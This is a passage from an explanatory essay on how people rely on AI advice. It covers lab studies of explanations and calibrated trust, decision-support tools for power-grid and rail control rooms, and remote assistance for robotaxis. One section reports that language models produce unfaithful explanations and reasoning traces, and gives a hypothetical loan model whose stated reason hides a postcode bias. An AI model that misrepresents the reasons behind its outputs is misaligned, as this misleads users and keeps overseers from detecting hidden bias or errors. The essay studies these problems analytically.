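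Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers to 76.9%, although people rated this combination highest for justification quality.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the system's answer was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. They chose to click, so they may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but an ordinary chatbot's links may not.

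Some of the system's explanations contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. In one case, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

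Two experiments from 2026 tested newer kinds of explanation. In one, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates saw answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of support, such as the reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before its final answer.

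| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures do not support their conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Arguments on both sides did best at preventing over-reliance, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a drop of 7 points could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had also shown people evidence for both answers, and this did not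 improve accuracy.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5, and selected the questions so that its answers were right on six. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. People shown explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people without explanations. The arguments written for the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

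Explanations did not help people solve visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing both the answer and an explanation. Their confidence rose with the explanation, but their accuracy did not. In another experiment, people who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities for every option corrected 37.5%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

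The results might differ because explanations are easier to check for LSAT questions than for visual puzzles. A reader can compare an argument about an LSAT question with the words of the question, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, much like the written directions for the mazes. Each group had only 20 people, though, so the large gain on the LSAT needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

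These mixed results are typical of research on explanations and reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as conflicting. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that measures such as marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduce over-reliance, but often take extra time and do not reliably help people choose when to rely on the model.

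### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. A language model can easily write an unfaithful one. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph each time. Both explanations were unfaithful because the researchers, not the model, had chosen the answers.

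People are poor judges of whether an explanation reflects how an AI reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model, DeepSeek R1, solved the problems and another, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations afterwards. Participants said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces R1 generated while solving the problems. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right.

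A model's reasoning trace may not faithfully show how it reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and other work that found only a loose link between whether a trace is correct and whether the final answer is. Most users don't see the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

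An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it lets people check the answer. A person can check a route through a maze by tracing it, however the program found it. But suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the explanation gives low income as the reason. The loan officer confirms that the income is low and accepts the decision. The next applicant from the same street will face the same hidden bias. To catch this, the bank would need to test how the model's decisions change when only the postcode changes.

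### Telling people where a model is weak

A system can also tell people how often it is right in similar cases, without explaining its answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people and a conventional prediction model, not a language model. Participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as education and working hours. The model was correct for 80% of them.

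The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display gave the first model's accuracy "for similar individuals" alongside its overall accuracy. Another group of participants saw the first model's confidence in each prediction instead.

People working alone got 78.0% right, and people who saw only the model's answers got 79.0%. Those who saw its accuracy for similar people got 81.5%, and those who saw its confidence got 82.5%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone.

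The researchers deliberately included some misleading figures. Four of the eight wrong predictions came with a low figure, which correctly indicated that the prediction might be wrong, and the other four came with a misleadingly high one. The table shows how the odds of following the advice differed from those of people who saw only the model's answer.

| Advice | With confidence figure | With accuracy for similar people |
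|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.61 times | 0.55 times |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

People relied on the numbers regardless of their quality. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people led to slightly better calibrated trust, but the two kinds of figure did not differ significantly. The second model distinguished right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time, so it was a rather weak guide to the first model's weaknesses. People benefited mainly from knowing which predictions were more doubtful than others, and a designer can provide that information without giving reasons for the predictions.

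### The average effect of working together

On average, a person and a machine together do worse than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The gap is small enough that a randomly chosen result from a combination would still beat one from the better party about 44% of the time. However, if people could reliably separate good advice from bad, the combination should beat either party alone.

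Combining people and AI brought gains when the people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, the machine was 87% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to 75% when people made the decisions with its help. People who are better at a task are presumably also better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat this kind of review. The agents search for new experiments, extract the results and update the analysis, following a plan the researchers registered in advance. In October 2026, it estimated the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). AI's lead over the people who advise or overrule it may have grown, but the two intervals overlap, so the increase could also come from chance or a different mix of studies.

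Both averages are consistent with advice helping people. In the experiment with meals, for example, people with advice did clearly better than people without it. But the averages mean that adding a person to check a more accurate machine often lowers accuracy, so an organisation that wants human oversight may have to accept more errors or find a way to help people check well.

### Explanations, a track record or training

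Researchers disagree about what that help should be. The case for explanations is strongest where people can easily check them. Where they can't, a track record seems a more honest basis for trust, since it shows how often the machine has been right without any claim about why. Behzad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which information about the model's accuracy increased trust, but making the model easier to interpret did not reliably do so. Both had only modest effects on how well people performed.

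Knowing a model's overall accuracy, however, doesn't help people decide which of its answers to doubt, because the figure is the same for every case. One group in the study by Behzad and colleagues learned that the model was 80% accurate. Their odds of following its advice rose by 31%, but they got 79.6% right, hardly more than the 79.0% scored by people who had not been told.

People who have to judge an adviser's record from experience may get it wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to attack, and the other recommended how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what happened later. They changed their strategy more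 after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser. A player could therefore lose trust in good advice and keep following the advice that had caused the defeat.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes a different basis for trust. Wood argues that people in medicine and war should at first treat opaque autonomous systems somewhat like working dogs, and think of themselves as handlers instead of users. A dog can't explain why it has stopped at a door, but its handler knows from training with it what that usually means, and when the dog is too tired or distracted to be dependable. The handler is also clearly responsible for what happens, and Wood wants the same to be true of people who work with autonomous systems.

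Wood also objects to treating trust as a single quantity. He draws on research by Malle and Ullman to separate trust in a system's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A weapon that holds fire when civilians are nearby will hit fewer targets, so a commander might rate it as less reliable at striking but more ethical. Peacekeepers could distrust a highly lethal drone that an army at war would trust, because their missions differ. The questionnaires in most of these experiments would not detect such differences.

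The argument is attractive because a handler doesn't need the machine's stated reasons to be faithful. But it rests on an analogy and includes no experiment to show that people trained as handlers catch more errors. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. The analogy's weakest point is probably that software can change overnight. After an update, a system may fail in situations where its handler has learned to depend on it, and every handler of the same system will face the problem at once.

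Handlers also need to see the results of what they and the system do, though judging by the naval game, they may still draw the wrong lessons. Knowing the task may matter as much as knowing the system. In the experiment with engineering exam problems, people who said they knew the solution correctly judged answers given without explanations 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. A hospital or an army can train its staff in both the task and the system, but someone who asks a chatbot about subjects as different as tax and rashes is unlikely to train in either.

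## Assistants in power-grid control rooms

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators at the French grid company RTE as highly trained engineers who can need months to learn an unfamiliar part of the network. They have little software that advises them. When they expect a problem, they mostly think of a remedy from experience, try it in a simulator, and try another if it fails.

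### A line close to its limit

A power line that carries too much current heats up and expands. If the overload lasts, automatic protection disconnects the line and its power shifts to other lines, which may also overload and cause a blackout.

Operators must prepare for failures that have not happened. Under the "N-1" rule, every line should stay within its limit even after the loss of any single element. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60% of their limit. If one fails, the other will carry 120%, so the operator has to act even though nothing is overloaded yet.

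The operator can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or cut back wind and solar power. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define each remedy's "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the remedy needs. If a line will disconnect at 3 p.m., a ten-minute switching operation can wait until 2:50 p.m., but a power station that takes two hours to start must get the order by 1 p.m.

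Switching is also much cheaper than redispatch. In a substation, lines and generators connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Suppose two generators feed 80 and 70 megawatts into a substation, and two lines with a limit of 90 megawatts each lead out of it. With the coupler closed, the shorter line carries 100 megawatts and the longer one 50. If the operator puts one generator and one line on each busbar and opens the coupler, the lines carry 80 and 70. This removes the overload, but if a line then fails, the generator on its busbar cannot deliver its power.

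In a real grid, each such change also shifts the flow on other lines, and the number of possible changes is enormous. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated grid of 118 substations with two busbars each. Its 532 connections allow up to 2<sup>532</sup> arrangements, a number with 161 digits. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), grid companies still make little use of switching to deal with overloads, partly because the right arrangement is hard to find.

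Three designs for helping operators have reached very different stages. All of them are advice systems that leave the decision to the operator.

| | RTE's assistant | Learning agent | GridOptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator gets | Alerts, priorities and advice in one interface | A suggested action when a line is near its limit | Several plans for the next day |
| Where the advice comes from | Learned models and simulation | A policy trained in a simulator | A search through possible arrangements |
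| Stage | Proposed | Tested on a simulated grid | Used in a control room |

### From forecast to plan

GridOptions belongs to the Dutch grid company TenneT. It covers nine substations in a region where new solar parks have changed the flow of power. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it prepares plans for operators, who check the next day's grid the evening before:

1. The software loads a model of the grid and the forecasts of supply and demand for the next day.
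2. For every permitted arrangement and hour, it estimates the load on each line, both with everything working and after each possible failure. It allows at most three open couplers and requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar, which rules out the split in the example above.
3. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row.
4. It combines them into plans for the whole day and scores each plan on line loading, the number of changes and the number of open couplers, among other things.
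5. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
6. It runs these through the slower, more accurate simulator that operators already use.
7. A dashboard shows the highest loading under each plan hour by hour, with problems in yellow or red. The operator can look up individual lines and switch positions before choosing a plan.

The fourth step depends on how many percentage points of loading one change of switches is worth. In a simplified version with made-up plans, the cost of a plan is its highest loading plus *w* for each change:

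| Plan | Highest loading | Changes | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 3 | Cost if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1 | 99 | 101 | **103** |
| B | 90% | 3 | 93 | **99** | 105 |
| C | 84% | 6 | **90** | 102 | 114 |

Choosing a value for *w* would be as hard for an operator as putting a number on an interruption would be for LookOut's users. GridOptions tries many random weights and keeps the best few plans for each, so the operator can compare plans instead of setting weights.

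This method can overlook good compromises. A plan with a loading of 95% and two changes lies between A and B, but it does not rank first for any value of *w*, so GridOptions would find it only as a runner-up.

In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds all the best trade-offs between four measures, within set limits on switching. A plan is a best trade-off if no other plan is better on one measure without being worse on another. They tested the method on TenneT's data for one very congested day, with 252,094 possible arrangements, and it found 83 such plans. One of them kept the highest loading to about 80%, with five changes and up to three open couplers. No plan that used the normal arrangement, with all couplers closed, at any point in the day was free of overloads,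 although operators prefer that arrangement when it is feasible.

The search took under three minutes once the line loads were known. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best plans, found only nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan free of overloads. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions, and their approximation of the power flows could miss some problems.

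About 164 million plans shared those 83 trade-offs, an average of about two million each. The choice between plans with the same trade-off must depend on something the four measures leave out, such as whether staff can operate a switch remotely. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for the software. Operators' objections can improve later advice this way, but only after an engineer has written each one as a rule.

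### GridOptions in the control room

In its first deployment, GridOptions simulated a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast instead of searching for new plans every evening. TenneT planned to update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The full search took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each day before they could safely use one.

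*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) presents a method intended to produce results in under 15 minutes on data from European grids. Even with software this fast, operators would need time to understand the results.

Viebahn and colleagues report that, in simulation, fairly simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. A 15% reduction would bring a line from 115% of its limit to 98%. The paper does not give the number of plans operators carried out or the money saved.

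The tool's eight users, all senior operators, took part in a test in the control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, gave them 11 small tasks, from finding an overload to looking up the switches that would relieve it. All eight finished, four of them without difficulty, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Three operators then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks. They rated its usability at 91.7 and their workload at 0, the lowest possible score.

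Trust was lower, at 69.2 out of 100. The questionnaire was largely about AI decision-support tools in general, which the operators had little experience with, so a low score does not necessarily mean they doubted GridOptions.

The test showed that operators can use the tool, but it also did not include a poor plan, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so whether operators would reject bad advice remains untested. The three who rated the workload may have found it light because nothing went wrong, and two of them had been chosen for their excellent results in the first part.

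Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives evidence for and against several options. That is plausible, since an operator who dislikes one plan can choose another instead of rejecting the advice altogether. But all the plans depend on the same forecast, so even plans that look very different may be wrong in the same way if that forecast overestimates wind in the north.

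### Agents that learn in a simulator

Dorfer and colleagues' agent learned its policy by trial and error on the simulated grid, where it scored higher when the lines were less overloaded. It uses a version of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising switching actions, a search simulates the result of each, and the network learns to suggest the actions that worked best.

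The agent can act every five minutes. If the grid is safe, it does nothing or moves the switches back towards their normal positions. Otherwise it compares the best switching action with a change in power-station output (redispatch) and picks whichever lowers the highest line load more. If neither is enough, it combines them. The agent kept the simulated grid running more often than redispatch alone, with a survival rate of 82% compared with 75%, and needed 60% less redispatch.

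In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) adapted it into a prototype assistant that offers an operator suggestions in real time. They also added a setting for how strongly the agent should prefer switching over redispatch. The table shows the effect of this setting when the agent ran alone on about 245 simulated days with overloads. Each figure is a percentage of the highest value in its column.

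| Preference for switching | Overload left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action taken | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 95.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 84.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

Combining the two remedies worked better than using either alone. But an operator could not easily guess a setting's effect, because raising it from 0 to 0.25 changes little, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts redispatch by almost four fifths. It would be easier for the operator to compare plans made with several settings, as GridOptions does with its weights.

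Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They let the agent plan switching for the expected wind, then raised or lowered the wind power by 10%, or raised it by 25% on one side of the grid (east or west) and lowered it by 25% on the other. More than 75% of the switching actions still left less congestion than doing nothing, but a few made the overloads much worse.

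Operators can struggle to tell a fragile action from a robust one because both can look equally good under the forecast. The researchers suggest adding a similar test to the assistant. An operator could then see that a plan would fail if the wind dropped, which is more useful than a general warning that forecasts are uncertain.

### An alarm before the agent is out of its depth

Control rooms have added screens and alarms over the years, and Marot and colleagues at RTE argue that operators can no longer supervise everything on dozens of screens. They propose an assistant that would use a single interface to sort tasks by urgency, show only the information each task needs, and recommend actions.

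They also worry that persuasive advice would gradually cause operators to lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when the advice fails. They propose regular training in which operators solve problems by hand.

An alarm could help operators deal with the agent's failures. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design by Marot and colleagues in which the agent alerts the operator in advance when confidence in its actions is low, so that the operator is not suddenly handed a problem they have not been following. The agent should also explain its incorrect actions afterwards.

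LookOut also had to determine when to ask the user, but it could ask as soon as it became uncertain. A grid operator may need 20 minutes to understand the problem and ten to carry out the switching. In that case, the software must predict that the agent will be in trouble and send an alarm at least 30 minutes before the line disconnects. The earlier it sends alarms, the more of them will probably be false, and operators may start to ignore them.

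### Learning from operators' choices

RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, an EU project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and also covers railways and air traffic. The project plans for three ways of dividing work between people and AI. In the first, people keep full control and AI supports them. In the second, people and AI learn from each other while making decisions together. In the third, AI takes control, subject to checks that it meets standards for trustworthiness.

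Mussi and colleagues give examples from rail. Under joint decision-making, dispatchers and software would both watch the traffic, propose timetable changes and check each other's proposals. This arrangement comes closest to a mixed-initiative system, because both the dispatchers and the software would decide on actions. Under high automation, the software would detect a delay, choose a response and carry it out, while a supervisor adjusted the software's priorities.

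For joint learning, the project's framework includes functions that collect operators' feedback on the advice and learn from their actions. One method the project has worked on is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices. For example, if an operator chooses plan A over plan C in the earlier table, then 98 + *w* must be less than 84 + 6*w*, so *w* is above 2.8. If the same operator prefers B to A on another day with the same options, *w* must be below 4. The software could then rank plans using a value of *w* between 2.8 and 4.

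However, the operator may have rejected C only because technicians were working in one of its substations. The software would then infer a dislike of switching that the operator does not have. Asking for the reason, as Westerbeck and colleagues did, would prevent this mistake but take more of the operator's time. Operators may also choose whichever plan appears first, in which case the software would mostly be learning from its own ranking.

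In the framework, operators are meant to learn too. For example, the software could let them explore alternatives or show them patterns in their own decisions so that they notice their biases.

So far, this exists as methods and test plans. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on the EU's research website, reports that by September 2025 the project had developed learning algorithms and simulators and defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring trust and workload. The summary gives no results from operators. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a later presentation, schedules the integration of the software components at RTE for April 2026. These components include a module that predicts when an agent will fail, which an alarm like the one described above would need. Of the project publications listed in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, only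 the GridOptions study has a title that mentions an evaluation with users of a control-room tool.

GridOptions still passes information only from software to operator. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) presents a version that operators could steer, designed after two sessions in which TenneT's operators thought aloud as they worked. In one scenario, an operator likes how a plan arranges one substation, keeps that part and asks for new plans for the rest. In another, a line has just failed, so the operator limits the search to one region and five minutes.

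These designs have no test results. Being able to adjust the plans might make operators more willing to use them, as it did for people who could adjust a model's forecasts. But steering a search would not by itself teach the software what operators prefer.

### Advice for controllers and train dispatchers

In air traffic, AI4REALNET is working on the decision to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage. Supervisors now make this decision without an integrated tool to advise them. One published field study, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), observed and interviewed UK controllers and trainees to find out how they build trust in everyday work. It did not test a tool, but it can help designers understand the teamwork a new one would have to fit into.

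*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a system that the company that runs Germany's rail network is testing in live operation in six areas, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. The system recommends changes such as letting a fast train overtake a late one.

The assistant takes a snapshot of the traffic and searches for up to 60 seconds for the plan with the least delay, giving some trains priority over others. It uses a plan only if it can prove the plan is within 10% of the best possible. For example, if a plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay and no plan can have less than 92, the gap is 8% and the plan passes.

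The company decided against a purely learned policy because it must treat competing train operators fairly and would struggle to justify decisions from a model it could not explain. Machine learning only suggests where the search should start, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot make a poor plan pass the 10% test.

Dispatchers can rate each recommendation with a thumbs up or down. The ratings are anonymous and include no reason, so a developer who sees a thumbs down still has to find out whether the advice was wrong or merely late.

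The pilots also revealed a problem with how dispatchers receive and act on advice, which has little to do with its quality. Recommendations appear in a separate window. A dispatcher has to read one, find the trains in the main control system, judge the idea and then telephone the signaller who sets the route. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations therefore go unused, especially when there are many conflicts and stress is high, which is when the assistant should help most. They do not say how often this happens.

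The company plans to build the assistant into its new control system. A dispatcher could then accept a recommendation with a click and pass it to the signaller, who could also accept or reject it. They would need to telephone only if they disagreed. If dispatchers then follow more of the advice, it may be because the procedure is easier rather than because they trust the assistant more.

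## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

When a driverless car asks remote staff for help, its software decides whether to follow their advice. This reverses the roles in the control rooms, where software advises and a person decides. Over-reliance here means that the software follows wrong advice from a person.

Companies call this remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares it to the help a dispatcher gives a human truck driver at an unusual road closure. Aurora's staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer or brake them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, works in much the same way.

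### From a question to a decision

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's 2026 letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, which his office published together with Aurora's, describe these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question. It may do this even when its software could confidently go on.
2. The system passes the question to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of request.
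3. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened before.
4. The assistant answers the question, tells the car which lane to use, or proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for a question from any other car.

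The process usually takes seconds, and the car remains in control throughout. Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of questions before remote staff answer. In a video Waymo published, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The remote assistant can't take control, so Waymo's system is not mixed-initiative by Jiang and Arkin's definition, and there can be no conflict over control like the one with the rescue robot. But nobody watches a Waymo car continuously, so if its software makes a mistake with high confidence, the car may never request help, a weakness the robot-gated arms also had.

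Advice also helps little when a car has to move immediately and its software won't move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an emergency in which a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

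### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week, the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The American staff include a team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

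That is one assistant for every 43 cars, so people can't be secretly driving them. If the cars average 15 mph, four million miles a week works out to about 1,600 cars moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant.

It says much less about how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. The number of answers then depends on how busy the assistants are, which Waymo has not disclosed:

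| Share of time spent answering | Answers per week | Answers per 100 rides | Miles driven per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,411,200 | 353 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 141,120 | 35 | 28 |
| 1% | 14,112 | 3.5 | 283 |

The same 70 people could be giving several answers per ride or one every 28 rides. The number of questions must be higher than the number of answers, because the cars withdraw most questions before they are answered.

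### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, compares their answers. The delays in the table are for a signal traveling one way between car and assistant. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

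| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst delay (milliseconds) | Where assistants work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | – | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | – | United States |
| Tesla | – | – | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | – | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
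| Zoox | – | 333 | United States |

Markey's office argues that every millisecond can matter, and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. Waymo replies that its cars never depend on an assistant to avoid a collision.

I find Waymo more convincing on this point. At 30 mph, a car travels 2.0 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250, so the extra delay from the Philippines adds about 1.3 metres. If the assistant takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car travels 67 metres. The advice can easily be out of date, mostly because people need time to think.

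Fatigue could matter more than the connection, given how far the radiologists' accuracy fell over a morning. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes.

Waymo is the only company where a large share of the assistants have no US driving licence. Its assistants in the Philippines need a local licence and a clean driving record. Waymo trains them on the rules of the roads where its cars drive, and retrains all assistants every six months. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one. Motional exempts a few assistants from its licence requirement because their disabilities prevent them from getting one.

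All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. May Mobility argues in its letter that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo calls the number of requests immaterial, since its cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests sent and the number of answers used, but Waymo treats both as trade secrets. It also withheld its internal procedures and any list of crashes or near misses in which remote advice played a part. Motional reported no such incidents.

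### Tesla's remote drivers of last resort

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may drive a car remotely in service. They normally give advice or issue small commands, such as nudging the car a short distance or changing its destination. According to Tesla's letter, if everything else fails, an operator can take direct control of a stationary or barely moving car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a mechanic.

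Operators can connect only when the software assigns them a request from the car or a passenger. The connection matters much more when an operator is steering than when one is giving advice. Tesla requires the software to check the connection's quality before an operator takes control, but it gave no figures for the delay or for how often this happens.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would not act on dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, is examining. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

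At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, so state law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

A Waymo robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

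Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain it. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds also seems unlikely to have caused it, because another car had time to pass between the question and the answer. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and a fault in the video could still have contributed.

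The incident also bears on a dispute about what to call these assistants. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Waymo insists that they only advise. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly and drove on after the assistant gave a one-word answer. The software made the final decision, but the assistant's judgement seems to have determined that decision.

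### When a car should accept the answer

Waymo's most specific assurance is about paths. It says in its letter that the car is designed to reject suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. If an assistant proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. The question in Austin was different because the car asked about something its system could not determine reliably, and it had no better source to check the answer against.

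It could still have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Here is how that might work, with made-up numbers. Suppose the car puts the probability that the signals are active at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" is then 0.02/0.98 times as likely if the signals are active as if they are not. The odds fall to

4 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.082

which is a probability of 7.5%.

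Whether 7.5% is low enough for the car to pass the bus depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it did for LookOut. If passing a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 0.1%, so it should wait here. Even a second "No" from another assistant, with an independent 2% chance of error, would only lower the probability to about 0.17%. A single "No" would be enough only if assistants were wrong less than once in 4,000 such questions.

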